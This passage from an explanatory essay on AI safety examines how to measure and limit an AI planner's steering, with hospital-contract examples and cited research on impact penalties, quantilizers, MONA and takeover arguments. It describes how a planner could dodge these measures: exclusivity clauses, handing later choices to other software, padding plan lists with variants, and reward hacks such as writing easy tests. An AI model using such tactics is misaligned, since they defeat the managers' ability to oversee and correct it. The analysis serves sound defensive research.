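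Model trainers face a version of this choice when they decide whether to keep the original reference or periodically replace it with the current model. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that, with a fixed reference, the penalty for moving away from it came to dominate training and left the model little room to improve. The researchers therefore reset the reference whenever scores fell sharply or levelled off, and scores recovered. After the first reset, they kept the rest of the set-up the same, and the model continued to improve. This is fair evidence that resets help, but each one also cleared the optimizer's memory of past updates, so the new reference may not be the only cause of the improvement.

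Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They found that resets lead a model towards behaviour that the reward scores more accurately, so it has fewer chances to exploit errors in the reward. If they are right, restarting a comparison can sometimes make a system better behaved as well as more capable.

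However, these trainers use the reference to keep learning stable, and a measurement that restarts with each new reference doesn't show how far the model has moved in total. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) refreshes its reference so that the model can progress "without allowing a single large drift". Several small drifts can still add up. Suppose a model uses some phrase in 1% of its answers, and the rate doubles between one reset and the next. Each time, the phrase is 1 bit more likely than under the latest reference. After six doublings, it appears in 64% of answers, 6 bits above where it began.

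*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes a related risk in repeating the whole cycle of feedback and training. Trainers can start each round from the original model or from the latest one. Starting from the latest keeps what it has learned, but later rounds may be unable to remove bad behaviour it picked up earlier.

### One comparison at the start

Vika also proposes calculating a single penalty before the agent does anything. The designers simulate everything the agent intends to do and compare the result with a simulated world in which it does nothing. If the agent plans to drive and stop at the light, the pedestrian survives, just as they would if the car stayed parked, so the penalty covers only moving the car. If it plans to run the light, the penalty also covers the pedestrian's death.

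This also addresses a weakness in ordinary rollouts that Lindner and colleagues identified. An inaction rollout assumes that the agent takes one action and then does nothing else, so a robot that jumps cannot prepare its landing. They recommended developing other rollouts, such as one in which the agent continues with its own policy. In the hospital, the planner might pick vendor A for one year and intend to bring in a competitor afterwards. A simulation in which the planner did nothing after the first pick would leave out the switch to the competitor.

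Judging the whole policy requires a much better model of the world. In reply to a reader, Vika explained that an inaction rollout needs only a prediction of what happens when the agent does nothing, while simulating the agent's whole policy needs a complete model of its environment. With 20 approved plans in each of four rounds, the hospital's planner could follow 20⁴, or 160,000, sequences, and most of the sets of approved plans it would choose from don't exist yet. Like any comparison over a fixed period, comparing whole sequences also leaves room for offsetting and misses later effects.

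A forecast made in round 1 also covers only the plan the planner had in round 1. The managers could hold the planner to that plan, but then they couldn't use what they learned from the first contract when they awarded the third. If they let the planner revise the plan, they would have to recalculate the penalty and choose again where the comparison starts.

### Tying its own hands

A planner whose baseline is going to change can disagree with its own later choices. Suppose that in round 1 the managers score intended picks against even draws from the start, and that by round 4 they will have switched to comparing with the current approved set. Under the round 1 baseline, a competitor is the better choice for the fourth contract, at 0.73 bits compared with 1.34 for A. Under the round 4 baseline, A is the better choice, at 0.32 bits compared with 2.32. The planner in round 1 would therefore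 accept up to 0.61 bits of extra steering to prevent its later self from picking A. It might choose a plan with a clause that bars A from the fourth contract.

An agent is dynamically inconsistent when it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. People can have this problem too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how certain situations and preferences can lead them to make a series of decisions that serve their long-term concerns badly.

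Armstrong argued in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* that impact penalties have this fault, whether they use the initial state, inaction or stepwise inaction baseline. In the example, a robot earns a reward for standing on a blue button eight steps away. Its penalty depends on how much easier or harder it becomes for the robot to reach a red button, which it has no reason to press. The direct route brings it within three squares of the red button. A detour that stays farther away takes 46 steps.

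Suppose that pressing red is worth 1 and loses a tenth of its value for every step of delay. If the robot starts seven squares from the red button, passes within three and finishes seven away again, the value of red to it rises from 0.48 to 0.73 and falls back. The robot is penalized for both changes, 0.50 in total. Now suppose that pressing red requires a step south, and that the robot can first block itself from moving south for 14 turns without using any time. The earliest it could press red is then turn 15, so the value of red drops from 0.48 to 0.21 and the robot gets a single penalty of 0.27. After that, moving doesn't affect how soon it could press red, so it walks straight to the blue button without further penalty.

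Under the starting-state and inaction baselines, the imagined robot stays seven squares from the red button. The real robot loses reward whenever it could press the button sooner than the imagined one could, so it again gains by limiting what it can do.

The robot's trick works because the penalty depends on what the robot could do. If the penalty depended only on whether someone had pressed the red button, the robot would gain nothing by blocking itself. The hospital's readings depend on who gets the records, so the trick does not carry over directly. If the managers announce at the start that they will score each round against that round's approved set, and do so, the planner's current goals will not conflict with its later ones, and it can add up the scores it expects.

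But such a planner still gains by shaping those later sets. Suppose one of A's plans in the first round includes an exclusive contract that lets only A's plans pass from then on. Picking it scores 2 bits for the choice of vendor in round 1 and 0 in later rounds, because an even draw from a set that contains only A's plans always gives A the contract. The planner's total falls from 4.38 bits to 2, and A still wins all four contracts.

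A reader of Armstrong's post noted that self-restriction can sometimes be useful, for example when an agent becomes more capable in one narrow area instead of gaining power in general. Whether a restriction is useful to the hospital also depends on what it restricts. The managers might welcome a clause that keeps the fourth contract open to competitors, but they would have good reason to reject an exclusivity clause if they noticed it.

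### Handing the choice to another system

An agent can also avoid a penalty by having another system act for it. Naiff and Goel raise this objection to measures based on what the agent itself is able to do. If such a measure penalizes gains in ability, the agent could build a second system with far greater abilities and leave its own unchanged. This works only if the second system acts independently, since its abilities would otherwise count as the agent's, and if the agent can create it without incurring a large penalty. Naiff and Goel add that an agent might get the same result by persuading a person to act for it.

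In plan selection, the counterpart is an approved plan that passes later decisions to someone or something else. Suppose the first contract includes software from vendor A, and the plan lets that software choose the suppliers for the next three contracts. The planner then makes no choices for the managers to score in rounds 2 to 4, whatever the software buys.

Measures based on the state of the world avoid part of this problem. Naiff and Goel note that such a measure counts the same changes whether the agent or its creation causes them. If the managers compare all four contracts with what even random draws from the start would have produced, A's gains still show up, even though the planner picked only once. The managers could also treat who makes the next decision as an outcome, but they would have to think of doing so. If one of 20 approved plans hands later choices to software, and the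 planner always picks that plan, the planner's steering on that outcome is 4.32 bits.

### A planner that ignores later rounds

The exclusive contract benefits only a planner that optimizes for its later scores. This suggests training the planner to optimize for the current round alone. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested such a method at Google DeepMind against multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together.

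Their agent learns from the reward for its current action plus an overseer's estimate of how useful that action will be later, not from the rewards that actually follow. The researchers proved that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so easy that almost any code would pass. With the new method, it received less of the measured reward, but its code did much better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. The other experiments used a two-step loan application task and a gridworld in which an agent could block a camera to be rewarded twice.

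Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't help with a single action that wins approval it doesn't deserve, and that an agent may still try to influence whoever gives the approval. They add that the multi-step strategies can come back if the overseer's approval depends on how things actually turned out, and that the agent won't discover good strategies its overseers can't understand. Because of this last limit, and because they considered the risks from early 2025 systems limited, the researchers did not recommend training those systems this way.

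A hospital planner trained this way would have no reason to pick A's booking system in order to make A's later plans easier to approve. The reviewers would have to judge, in round 1, whether giving A the records would narrow their choices in later rounds, and in this example they never considered the vendor. The training also would not remove a simple preference for A. A planner that preferred A's plan in each round, without considering the next round, would still give A all four contracts, and the managers' readings would still fall from 2 bits to 0.32.

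## Is an unsteered choice safe, and is a steered one harmful?

Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but it can be disastrous for a system that has to keep controlling something. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, which will soon crash if the driver lets go of the wheel. The problem is worst for the stepwise inaction baseline, because it involves comparing the driver's action with letting go at every moment of the journey.

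Suppose an impact penalty compares each turn of the wheel with a simulation in which the AI driver does nothing. At every bend, the simulated car leaves the road. If a crash counts as a deviation of 1 and the measure counts gains as well as losses, every bend the car gets round safely adds 1 to the total deviation. The AI receives a penalty of 30β for driving safely round 30 bends, but none for letting the car crash at the first. A measure that counts only losses, such as the relative reachability of Krakovna and colleagues, doesn't penalize safe steering, but it misses damage less serious than a crash. If the AI scrapes the car along a barrier, the measure compares the scraped car with a wrecked one and finds no loss.

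Experts could sometimes design a default they know is safe, such as slowing down and pulling over. Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible, and they regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem.

A baseline that contains a crash isn't necessarily a mistake, since Vika's baselines represent only what happens by default. If someone dies while an agent sits unused, the death is not part of the agent's impact. Likewise, the simulated crash is what happens when nobody steers the car, and isn't a recommendation. The baseline becomes dangerous when designers penalize the AI for deviating from it, because the AI can then reduce its penalty by moving towards whatever the baseline contains.

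### What a random draw can pick

An even draw from the hospital's 20 approved plans is a default in the same sense. It may be a reasonable zero point for measuring steering, but it is as likely to pick a harmful plan as any other. Suppose plan 17 uses software that drops patients' allergy warnings when it merges two records, and the reviewers missed this. An even draw would pick that plan one time in 20.

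If 15 of the 20 plans used that software, the draw would endanger patients 75% of the time. A planner that noticed the fault and always chose one of the other five plans would show log₂(1/0.25), or 2 bits, of steering. A planner that always gives the records to vendor A also shows 2 bits.

So the danger of an unsteered pick depends on the plans in the pool. Rob Bensinger takes an extreme view of one pool in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a 2023 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write, with odds that depend on length. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve some technological goal far beyond human ability, such as inventing software that runs a fast copy of a human brain. He argues that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

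Bensinger reasons that a goal this hard usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers as many resources as possible and removes whatever might stop it. Both endanger people, who depend on food, water and air that the plan could put to other uses, and who could build a rival AI. He thinks the danger comes from the task itself, and that the vast majority of plans for such a task are dangerous even without a malicious planner.

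One step in Bensinger's argument looks weak. A reader objected in the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* that plans which seize resources may be likelier to succeed without being more common among the plans that succeed. They may also be longer. Suppose each extra bit of text halves a plan's chance of being drawn. A takeover plan that needs 10 more bits than a harmless plan is then 1/1,024 as likely to be drawn. Takeover plans of that length would have to outnumber the harmless ones by more than a thousand to one before a draw was more likely to pick one. Perhaps they do, but the argument doesn't show it.

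Another reader accepted most of the conclusion but found the argument circular. The reader thought most short plans that work would tell people to run a strange program that creates a powerful AI, and then to obey it. The danger would then come from the AI, but the danger of AI is what the argument was supposed to explain. Bensinger replied that this only adds a step, since most short plans that achieve very hard goals would still be deadly.

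The researcher Quintin Pope raised a more basic objection in the discussion of Bensinger's post *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Bensinger claims that AI developers are on course to build systems whose plans are more like random ones than like those of brilliant people, though he grants in a footnote that neither comparison is very good. Pope argued that anyone can describe any method of producing plans as a random draw with some set of odds, so Bensinger has to say which odds he means and how they differ from those of human learning. Another reader noted that people could ask an AI to predict what a human would do and then follow that plan, which would come from a very different pool.

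These objections leave the argument plausible for superhuman goals but weak for ordinary ones. Hospitals already know how to cut waiting lists by eight weeks, so a successful plan doesn't need world-changing technology. The argument matters more for the kind of project Drexler has in mind, in which people use superintelligent-level systems to do what they could not do themselves. If the AI recommends dangerous actions, having people carry them out makes them little safer.

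### What review changes

One sceptic in the comments thought that people and slightly superhuman AI systems, working under the usual scientific reviews and checks, would not be much more dangerous than science is now. He pointed out that the builders of the first atomic bomb checked that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. But they could check only because someone had thought of that danger.

Suppose the hospital's planner writes 100 plans, of which 20 would harm patients, and the reviewers pass half of the 80 harmless ones. What they pass along with these depends on what they can see:

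| The reviewers' view of the harm | Harmful plans passed | Harmless plans passed | Harmful share of the approved set |
|---|---|---|---|
| They catch nine in ten harmful plans | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| They can't see it | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| They can't see it, and it improves a plan's score | 16 | 40 | 29% |

In the second row, the harmful plans pass at the same rate as the others, so their share is the same as before the review. In the third row, their share is higher than it would be with no review. This could happen if software without proper allergy checks is cheaper, because the reviewers score cost and would then unknowingly favour the faulty plans.

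On Bensinger's premise, even good reviewers could approve mostly deadly plans. If 990 of 1,000 plans are deadly and the reviewers catch nine in ten of those, 99 deadly plans get through. If they also pass half of the ten harmless plans, 95% of the approved set is deadly. A uniformly random choice from that set would almost certainly be disastrous. A planner that always chose one of the five harmless plans would show 4.4 bits of steering, and that steering would be beneficial.

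### Picking at random from the best

Always taking the highest-scoring plan is risky too, because the score may leave out something important. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced work by its research fellow Jessica Taylor, gives the example of a system designed to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's proposal, the quantilizer, is a compromise between choosing at random and choosing the top-scoring option. It starts from a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each option. It ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks at random among those.

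The appeal of the method is a guarantee that holds even if nobody knows which options are harmful. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The plans in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. The rest get zero, and a plan on the boundary may get part of its share. No plan's probability can therefore rise by more than a factor of 1/q:

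Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a would do, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ_a Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ_a D(a)·c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of a draw from the base distribution.

In the hospital, with one harmful plan in 20 and q at 0.25, the quantilizer keeps the five highest-scoring plans and picks each with probability 0.2. If the harmful plan is among the five, the chance of harm rises from 5% to 20%. If it isn't, the chance falls to zero. The managers don't know which is the case, so they can rely only on the limit of 20%. A smaller q gives better scores and a weaker guarantee:

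| q | Plans kept | Highest possible chance of harm | Relative entropy from an even draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5% | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 20% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 50% | 3.32 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 100% | 4.32 |

Limiting the planner's bits of steering, shown in the last column, would not give the managers the same protection. A planner that picks the harmful plan half the time, and otherwise draws evenly from the other 19, has only 1.2 bits of steering. That is less than the quantilizer with q at 0.25, yet its chance of harm is 50%. This is possible because relative entropy is an average over all the plans, while the quantilizer limits how much more likely each plan can become.

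Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee in a form that shows how to choose q. A plan's true value is its score plus a part that the score leaves out. If that part is never positive and lowers the true value by at most k on average in the base distribution, the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average score minus k/q.

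Suppose the 20 plans score 8 points on average, the top five average 12, the best scores 14, and hidden harms subtract an average of 1 point per plan. An even draw from all 20 is then worth 8 − 1, or 7. An even draw from the top five is worth at least 12 − 4, or 8, because at worst those five contain all 20 points of harm. Always picking the best plan guarantees only 14 − 20, or −6, because that one plan might contain all the harm. Taylor proved that, under these assumptions, the strategy with the best guarantee is always a quantilizer with some value of q.

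The guarantee disappears if hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large. Suppose one plan would do 100 points of hidden harm and another would prevent an outbreak, a hidden benefit of 100 points. These effects cancel out on average in an even draw from all the plans. But if the quantilizer draws evenly from the top five, and only the harmful plan is among them, it loses 20 points on average. When hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only drawing from the base distribution itself keeps the guarantee.

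Carey's experiments had mixed results. He used three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. In each one, the score the agent received was a poor guide to what its designers wanted. The hopping robot, for instance, earned points for leaning forward, so an agent that maximized its points leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers, which used human demonstrations as their base distribution, did better than the maximizing agents on all three tasks.

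However, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation of the demonstrations on two of the tasks. They clearly did better only in hopping, and only with q at 0.01. In pinball, the one task that met the conditions of the guarantee, they did worse than imitation. The trained networks only approximated a true quantilizer, which may partly explain these results. The abstract is more positive, claiming that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

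Repetition also weakens the guarantee. Suppose a harm occurs only if the planner picks one particular plan out of 20 in each of four rounds. If every plan were equally likely, the chance of harm would be one in 160,000. With q at 0.25 in every round, it could be as high as one in 625, which is 256 times greater.

The guarantee is relative to the base distribution. If the reviewers can't see the harm and 20% of the approved set is harmful, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 only limits the chance of choosing a harmful plan to 80%. If 30% is harmful, the formula gives 120%, so it sets no limit. A quantilizer can make a safe pool more useful without adding much risk, but it can't be relied on for safety when much of the pool is harmful.

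### A learned copy of the staff

A safer base distribution could come from people the managers trust. Staff can't make every choice themselves, so the managers might train a model on the staff's past choices and tell the planner to stay close to that model. Language-model developers do something similar with a reference model that only predicts text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this protects less than it appears to.

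Suppose the staff would never pick plan 13. The model was trained on a limited number of their choices, which can't rule out that they would, so it gives plan 13 a probability of 1%. A planner that picks plan 13 in 1% of cases and otherwise matches the model's predictions has zero relative entropy from the model but infinite relative entropy from the staff. Training pushes the model to give a reasonable probability to everything the staff do, but it doesn't push the probability of everything else to zero.

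Cohen and colleagues proved that the gap is widest in new situations. If the hospital group were about to reorganize its pharmacies for the first time, two theories would fit all of the staff's past choices equally well. One is that they choose sensibly in every project. The other is that they choose sensibly until the first pharmacy project and then pick whatever earns the planner the most reward. The second theory is absurd, but existing data can't rule it out.

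An ideal learner can penalize the second theory only for its extra length, halving its odds for each additional bit of description. If the theory needs 20 more bits, its odds are about a millionth of the first theory's. A planner can then behave exactly as the second theory describes for a total penalty of roughly 20 bits, however many rounds follow. Maximizing reward is dangerous here because it has such a short description.

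More data would help only by using up simple first-time events, which happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by asking what the simplest unprecedented event was in the most recent month of your life and in your second month. They proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

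They looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral. In a simulated conversation, an agent wrote a teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent got more reward the more positive the student sounded, but its relative entropy from Mixtral over the whole conversation was limited to either 14 or 29 bits. With the 29-bit limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward.

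The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With the smaller budget, the agent established this pattern only some of the time. That budget leaves room for behavior with odds of one in 22,000, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of Mixtral's training conversations contained a teacher who behaved like this. Another language model, comparing transcripts, chose the original Mixtral teacher over the agent with the larger budget 89% of the time.

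The experiment used one model and only a few training runs, and the theorem concerns an ideal learner that nobody could build. The results support the claim that imitators fail to rule out simple behaviour and that agents exploit this. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show that the behaviour was simple because it maximized reward, which the theorem also requires.

They also found that total variation makes a poor limit on a planner, even when the base is a perfect copy of the trusted staff. Under a limit of 0.1, the planner could pick plan 13 one time in ten, although the staff would never pick it. A limit on relative entropy from the staff themselves would rule out plan 13. Total variation is still useful for counting extra contracts.

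Their own remedy is a more cautious imitator. It keeps every theory of how the staff choose that is still reasonably likely, and gives each option the lowest probability that any of those theories gives it. If one theory gives plan 13 a probability of 1% and another gives it zero, the imitator gives it zero. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help the rest of the time. If they add up to 0.7, it asks 30% of the time. As long as the true theory is among those it keeps, staying close to this imitator means staying at least as close to the staff.

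Nobody yet knows how to build the cautious imitator at a realistic scale, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. The hospital's managers could easily copy one part of it by asking the staff themselves whenever a project is unlike any they've handled before.

### A small departure can do more harm

Always picking the best of 20 plans and always picking the worst both count as 4.32 bits of steering, because the number measures how far the choice departs from an unsteered one, not whether it is better or worse.

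Lindner and colleagues show how this affects a penalty, using the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant. The AI earns reward for production and loses reward for each kilogram of waste the plant releases beyond what it would release if it weren't running. It can choose among several reactions, some of which release harmless gases such as oxygen and others poisons.

Suppose two reactions both earn 50 for production, and the AI is penalized β for each kilogram of gas released. One reaction releases 100 kg of oxygen and scores 50 − 100β. The other releases 10 kg of toxic gas and scores 50 − 10β. The AI chooses the toxic gas at every β between 0 and 5 and shuts down the plant above 5, so no value of β makes it choose the oxygen. The same kind of penalty would discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

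In the hospital, plan 9 might change the opening hours of 40 clinics, while plan 14 changes a single default dose in the prescribing software. If the managers count changed arrangements, plan 9 is 40 times as far from the present as plan 14, even though the new dose could kill someone.

A deviation measure could give toxic gas more weight than oxygen, and doses more weight than opening hours. But someone would have to supply those weights for every effect that matters, which Lindner and colleagues regard as an unsolved problem. They also suggest a more modest use, treating a large value as a reason to ask the designers for feedback. That would suit the hospital, where reviewers are available to answer, but it would not alert them to plan 14.

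### When every plan changes everything

Even the size of a departure can be hard to measure. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences grow until two histories have little in common. Lindner and colleagues point out that almost any action then leads to a world very different from the baseline. An agent that loses reward for those differences will do nothing. If its designers lower the penalty until it acts, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real harm. A planner that has to pick a plan can't do nothing, so every plan measures as a large departure.

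Suppose the hospital group has 10,000 patients, each with a 3% chance of catching flu in a waiting room this winter. Any new booking system changes who sits next to whom. About 300 people will fall ill under the reference plan and about 300 under the planner's pick, but they will mostly be different people. If the managers compare the two plans patient by patient, they can expect to find 582 people who fall ill under one but not the other. They would expect about the same number if they compared the reference plan with a version that moved a few early appointments by five minutes.

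Suppose another plan crowds the waiting rooms and raises each patient's risk to 4%. The expected number of differences is 676, only 16% more, although 100 more people will fall ill.

Counting total cases instead of named patients would reveal the problem here. Armstrong and Levinstein recommended coarse descriptions of this kind, but Lindner and colleagues note that chaos can affect those too. One unlucky infection might close a ward, which would show up in any summary of the winter.

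Comparing probabilities works better than comparing single histories, because it removes random variation and leaves the effect of the plan. In the charity's clinic example, adding up the differences in each patient's chance of illness gives 0 for the harmless booking system and 10,000 × 0.01, or 100, for the crowded waiting rooms.

This depends on whose probabilities are used. If the planner could predict every infection, its probabilities would all be close to 0 or 1, and the 582 differences would return. Lindner and colleagues expect chaos to cause more trouble for agents that predict well, but they don't want to limit prediction, because an agent needs it to avoid side effects. The managers could use probabilities based on what the reviewers know, though these would leave out any danger that only the planner has noticed.

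Probabilities don't separate good effects from bad ones either. A plan that spaced out the appointments and cut each patient's risk from 3% to 2% would also score 100.

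## Who decides which plans the reference is drawn from?

An even draw and a quantilizer both need a pool of plans, which was given in the examples so far. In practice the planner usually writes the pool, so it supplies part of the reference that managers want to use to measure its steering.

Impact penalties are less vulnerable to this. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent's actions include a no-op, and they have the designer supply the other goals that the penalty uses to measure change. The agent's earlier actions can't change which action is the no-op, though they can affect what happens after it. If the designers gave a robot two identical buttons for moving left, the penalty wouldn't change, because it compares each action only with doing nothing.

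### The same pick from a different list

In the hospital, five of the 20 approved plans use vendor A, so a planner that always picks A shows 2 bits of steering against an even draw. Suppose the planner had also written ten variants of A's plans that change only the start date or the layout of the booking page. The reviewers approved the originals, so they approve these too. Now 15 of 30 plans use A, and always picking A counts as only 1 bit. A planner that always avoids A would go from 0.42 bits to 1, so the two planners would seem to steer equally.

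Plans that nobody listed don't count. If the planner had written only plans with vendor A, an even draw would always give A the records, and picking A would show no steering. The reviewers would have no reason to notice, since they check each plan against the pass mark and never see the missing ones. This could happen without intent, because a model whose training text often mentioned A might write more plans with A, in more versions.

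The managers could instead sort the plans into those with A and those without, toss a coin to choose a group, and draw a plan from it. A's chance would be one half with or without the ten variants. But if the other 15 plans come from two competitors, B and C, the managers could just as reasonably make three groups, one for each company.

| Reference draw | A's chance | Steering shown by always picking A |
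|---|---|---|
| 20 plans, counted singly | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| 30 plans, counted singly | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two groups, with A and without | 1/2 | 1 |
| Three groups, one for each company | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| A list containing only A's plans | 1 | 0 |

In each row, A gets the records.

### Equal chances for what?

An even draw applies the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no known reason to favour any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) shows how this can go wrong, using the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. If all side lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube has sides of at most half a foot is 1/2. But those same cubes are the ones with faces of at most a quarter of a square foot, so if all face areas are equally likely, the probability is 1/4.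 If all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published puzzles of this kind in the 1880s. In the best known, a triangle with equal sides has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a random chord, a straight line from one point on the circle to another. The probability that the chord is longer than the triangle's side is 1/3 if one picks its endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random. By coincidence, three of the draws in the table give vendor A these same chances.

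A finite list can cause the same problem, though Bertrand blamed the infinite number of possible chords. The encyclopedia quotes Terrence Fine's objection that someone who knows nothing about a set of alternatives also knows nothing about their combinations or subdivisions. Applying the principle to the original set, the combinations or the subdivisions gives different probabilities. We subdivide the alternatives when we split one of A's plans into three versions, and combine them when we treat all of B's and C's plans as one group.

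Physicists faced a similar choice in counting the ways that particles can occupy different states. One way of dividing up the possibilities gives the right statistics for photons, and another gives the right ones for electrons. Physicists needed experiments to learn which division suited which particle. The managers cannot run a comparable experiment, because someone must define "unsteered" before anyone can measure how often an unsteered planner would pick A.

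Defenders of the principle point out that it often works. If a prize is behind one of three doors, almost everyone accepts that a guess has a 1/3 chance of being right. But the contestant didn't build the doors, and the equal chances would be less convincing if the contestant could add another door next to a favourite and count both.

In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel identifies two possible ways to resolve the paradox: treat the chord question as several questions, each with its own answer, or find a further principle that selects one answer. Edwin Jaynes tried the second, arguing that problems in which we have the same knowledge should get the same probabilities, however they are worded. The encyclopedia counts this as progress when it gives a unique answer. Shackel argues that Jaynes solved a narrower problem than Bertrand's, and that neither approach saves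 the general principle of indifference.

The managers can still use the first approach by specifying an even draw over these 20 plans and calculating an exact figure. Shackel argues against the claim that ignorance alone determines the probabilities, which the managers don't need to make. They would be wrong only if they presented the 2 bits as the one neutral answer.

To use Jaynes's approach, someone would have to say which changes to a list of plans leave the problem the same. Adding a plan with a different start date probably does, but adding one with a different vendor probably doesn't. To tell these cases apart, they would have to know that the vendor matters and the start date doesn't.

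A related difficulty came up in work on side effects. Amodei and colleagues had considered limiting an agent's empowerment, roughly the amount of control its actions give it over what it will observe later. Turner and colleagues objected that empowerment is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". Suppose a robot on a large empty grid can stay put or move one square in four directions. It can reach five squares with one action, which gives it log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of control over its next position. If the designers instead define one action as two such moves, the same robot on the same grid can reach 13 squares, which gives it 3.70 bits.

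The parallel applies to how the managers group plans, but not to how many copies the planner writes. A second button for moving left wouldn't let the robot reach any new squares, so its empowerment would stay the same. An even draw is worse because it changes with the number of copies as well as with the grouping.

### Copies on the ballot

People who study elections have worked on the problem of copies for decades. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Tideman (1987) recalls running for class treasurer against Michelle at age 12. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's supporters all preferred Michelle to him, Michelle would have beaten him easily without Charlotte on the ballot.

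Tideman calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them or tied with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether the group wins or whether any particular outsider wins. The extra candidate in the treasurer's election hurt her own side, whereas extra plans in an even draw raise the chance that their side is picked.

Tideman also discusses a case very close to the approved set. Under approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. If several identical candidates tie with a different one, and officials choose among them all with equal odds, then the more copies there are, the more likely one of them is to win. Tideman's repair puts the voters in random order. The first voter who approved some of the tied candidates but not others eliminates the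 ones they didn't approve, and so on down the list. If several candidates remain because no voter distinguished between them, officials can draw among them with equal odds.

This wouldn't help the hospital if every reviewer passed all 20 plans, because the procedure would go straight to the even draw. Tideman considers that draw harmless, since the voters see no difference between the remaining candidates. That is a good reason in an election, but the hospital's reviewers treated the vendors alike only because their checklist didn't mention vendors.

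Tideman's other device, for breaking ties under a rule based on rankings, works better here. He suggests picking a voter at random and electing the tied candidate whom that voter ranks highest. The managers could ask eight reviewers to rank the plans, then use a random reviewer's favourite as the reference. If three of the eight put one of A's plans first, A's chance is 3/8, and always picking A shows 1.42 bits. Adding ten variants that every reviewer ranks right beside the originals changes neither number. However, any leaning the reviewers have towards A becomes part of the reference, just as the staff's leaning does when they choose.

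Candidates are easier to copy when they are documents. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, note that anyone can enter a near-duplicate of a draft in a vote on drafts, or a slightly retrained version of an AI model in a public ranking of models. They add that independence of clones does not determine which clone should win. In one example, a rule that is independent of clones elects one of two clones although 9 of the 12 voters prefer the other.

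They therefore favour a stricter condition, composition consistency. A rule that meets it gives the same result as choosing first among groups of clones and then within the winning group. Drawing a vendor and then one of its plans also has these two stages, but it protects only the outcome that defines the groups.

Suppose one of A's five original plans stores patient records abroad, and all ten variants are versions of that plan. With three vendors, the draw originally picked storage abroad with probability 1/3 × 1/5, or about 7%. After the planner adds the variants, the probability is 1/3 × 11/15, or about 24%. A planner that always stores records abroad would go from 3.91 bits to 2.03, although A's chance of being drawn is still 1/3. Treating the 11 near-identical plans as one plan within A's group restores the original figure. Berker and colleagues use a tree to track such nested groups,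 but they identify clones from voters' rankings, so the managers would again need the reviewers to rank the plans.

Another approach gives less weight to options that resemble others. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies how developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. The standard method ranks answers by average win rate, so adding near-copies of an answer can change the ranking. Suppose people prefer answer X to Y 90% of the time, Z to Y 60% of the time and Z to X 80% of the time. Z's average win rate is 70%, and X's is 55%. Adding four near-copies of Y raises X's average to 78% and lowers Z's to 63%, so X now ranks first even though most people still prefer Z to X.

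Procaccia and colleagues proved that the standard method has this weakness and that their weighted version limits the effect. In a small experiment with answers and preferences generated by language models, copies changed the standard method's results much more than the weighted version's.

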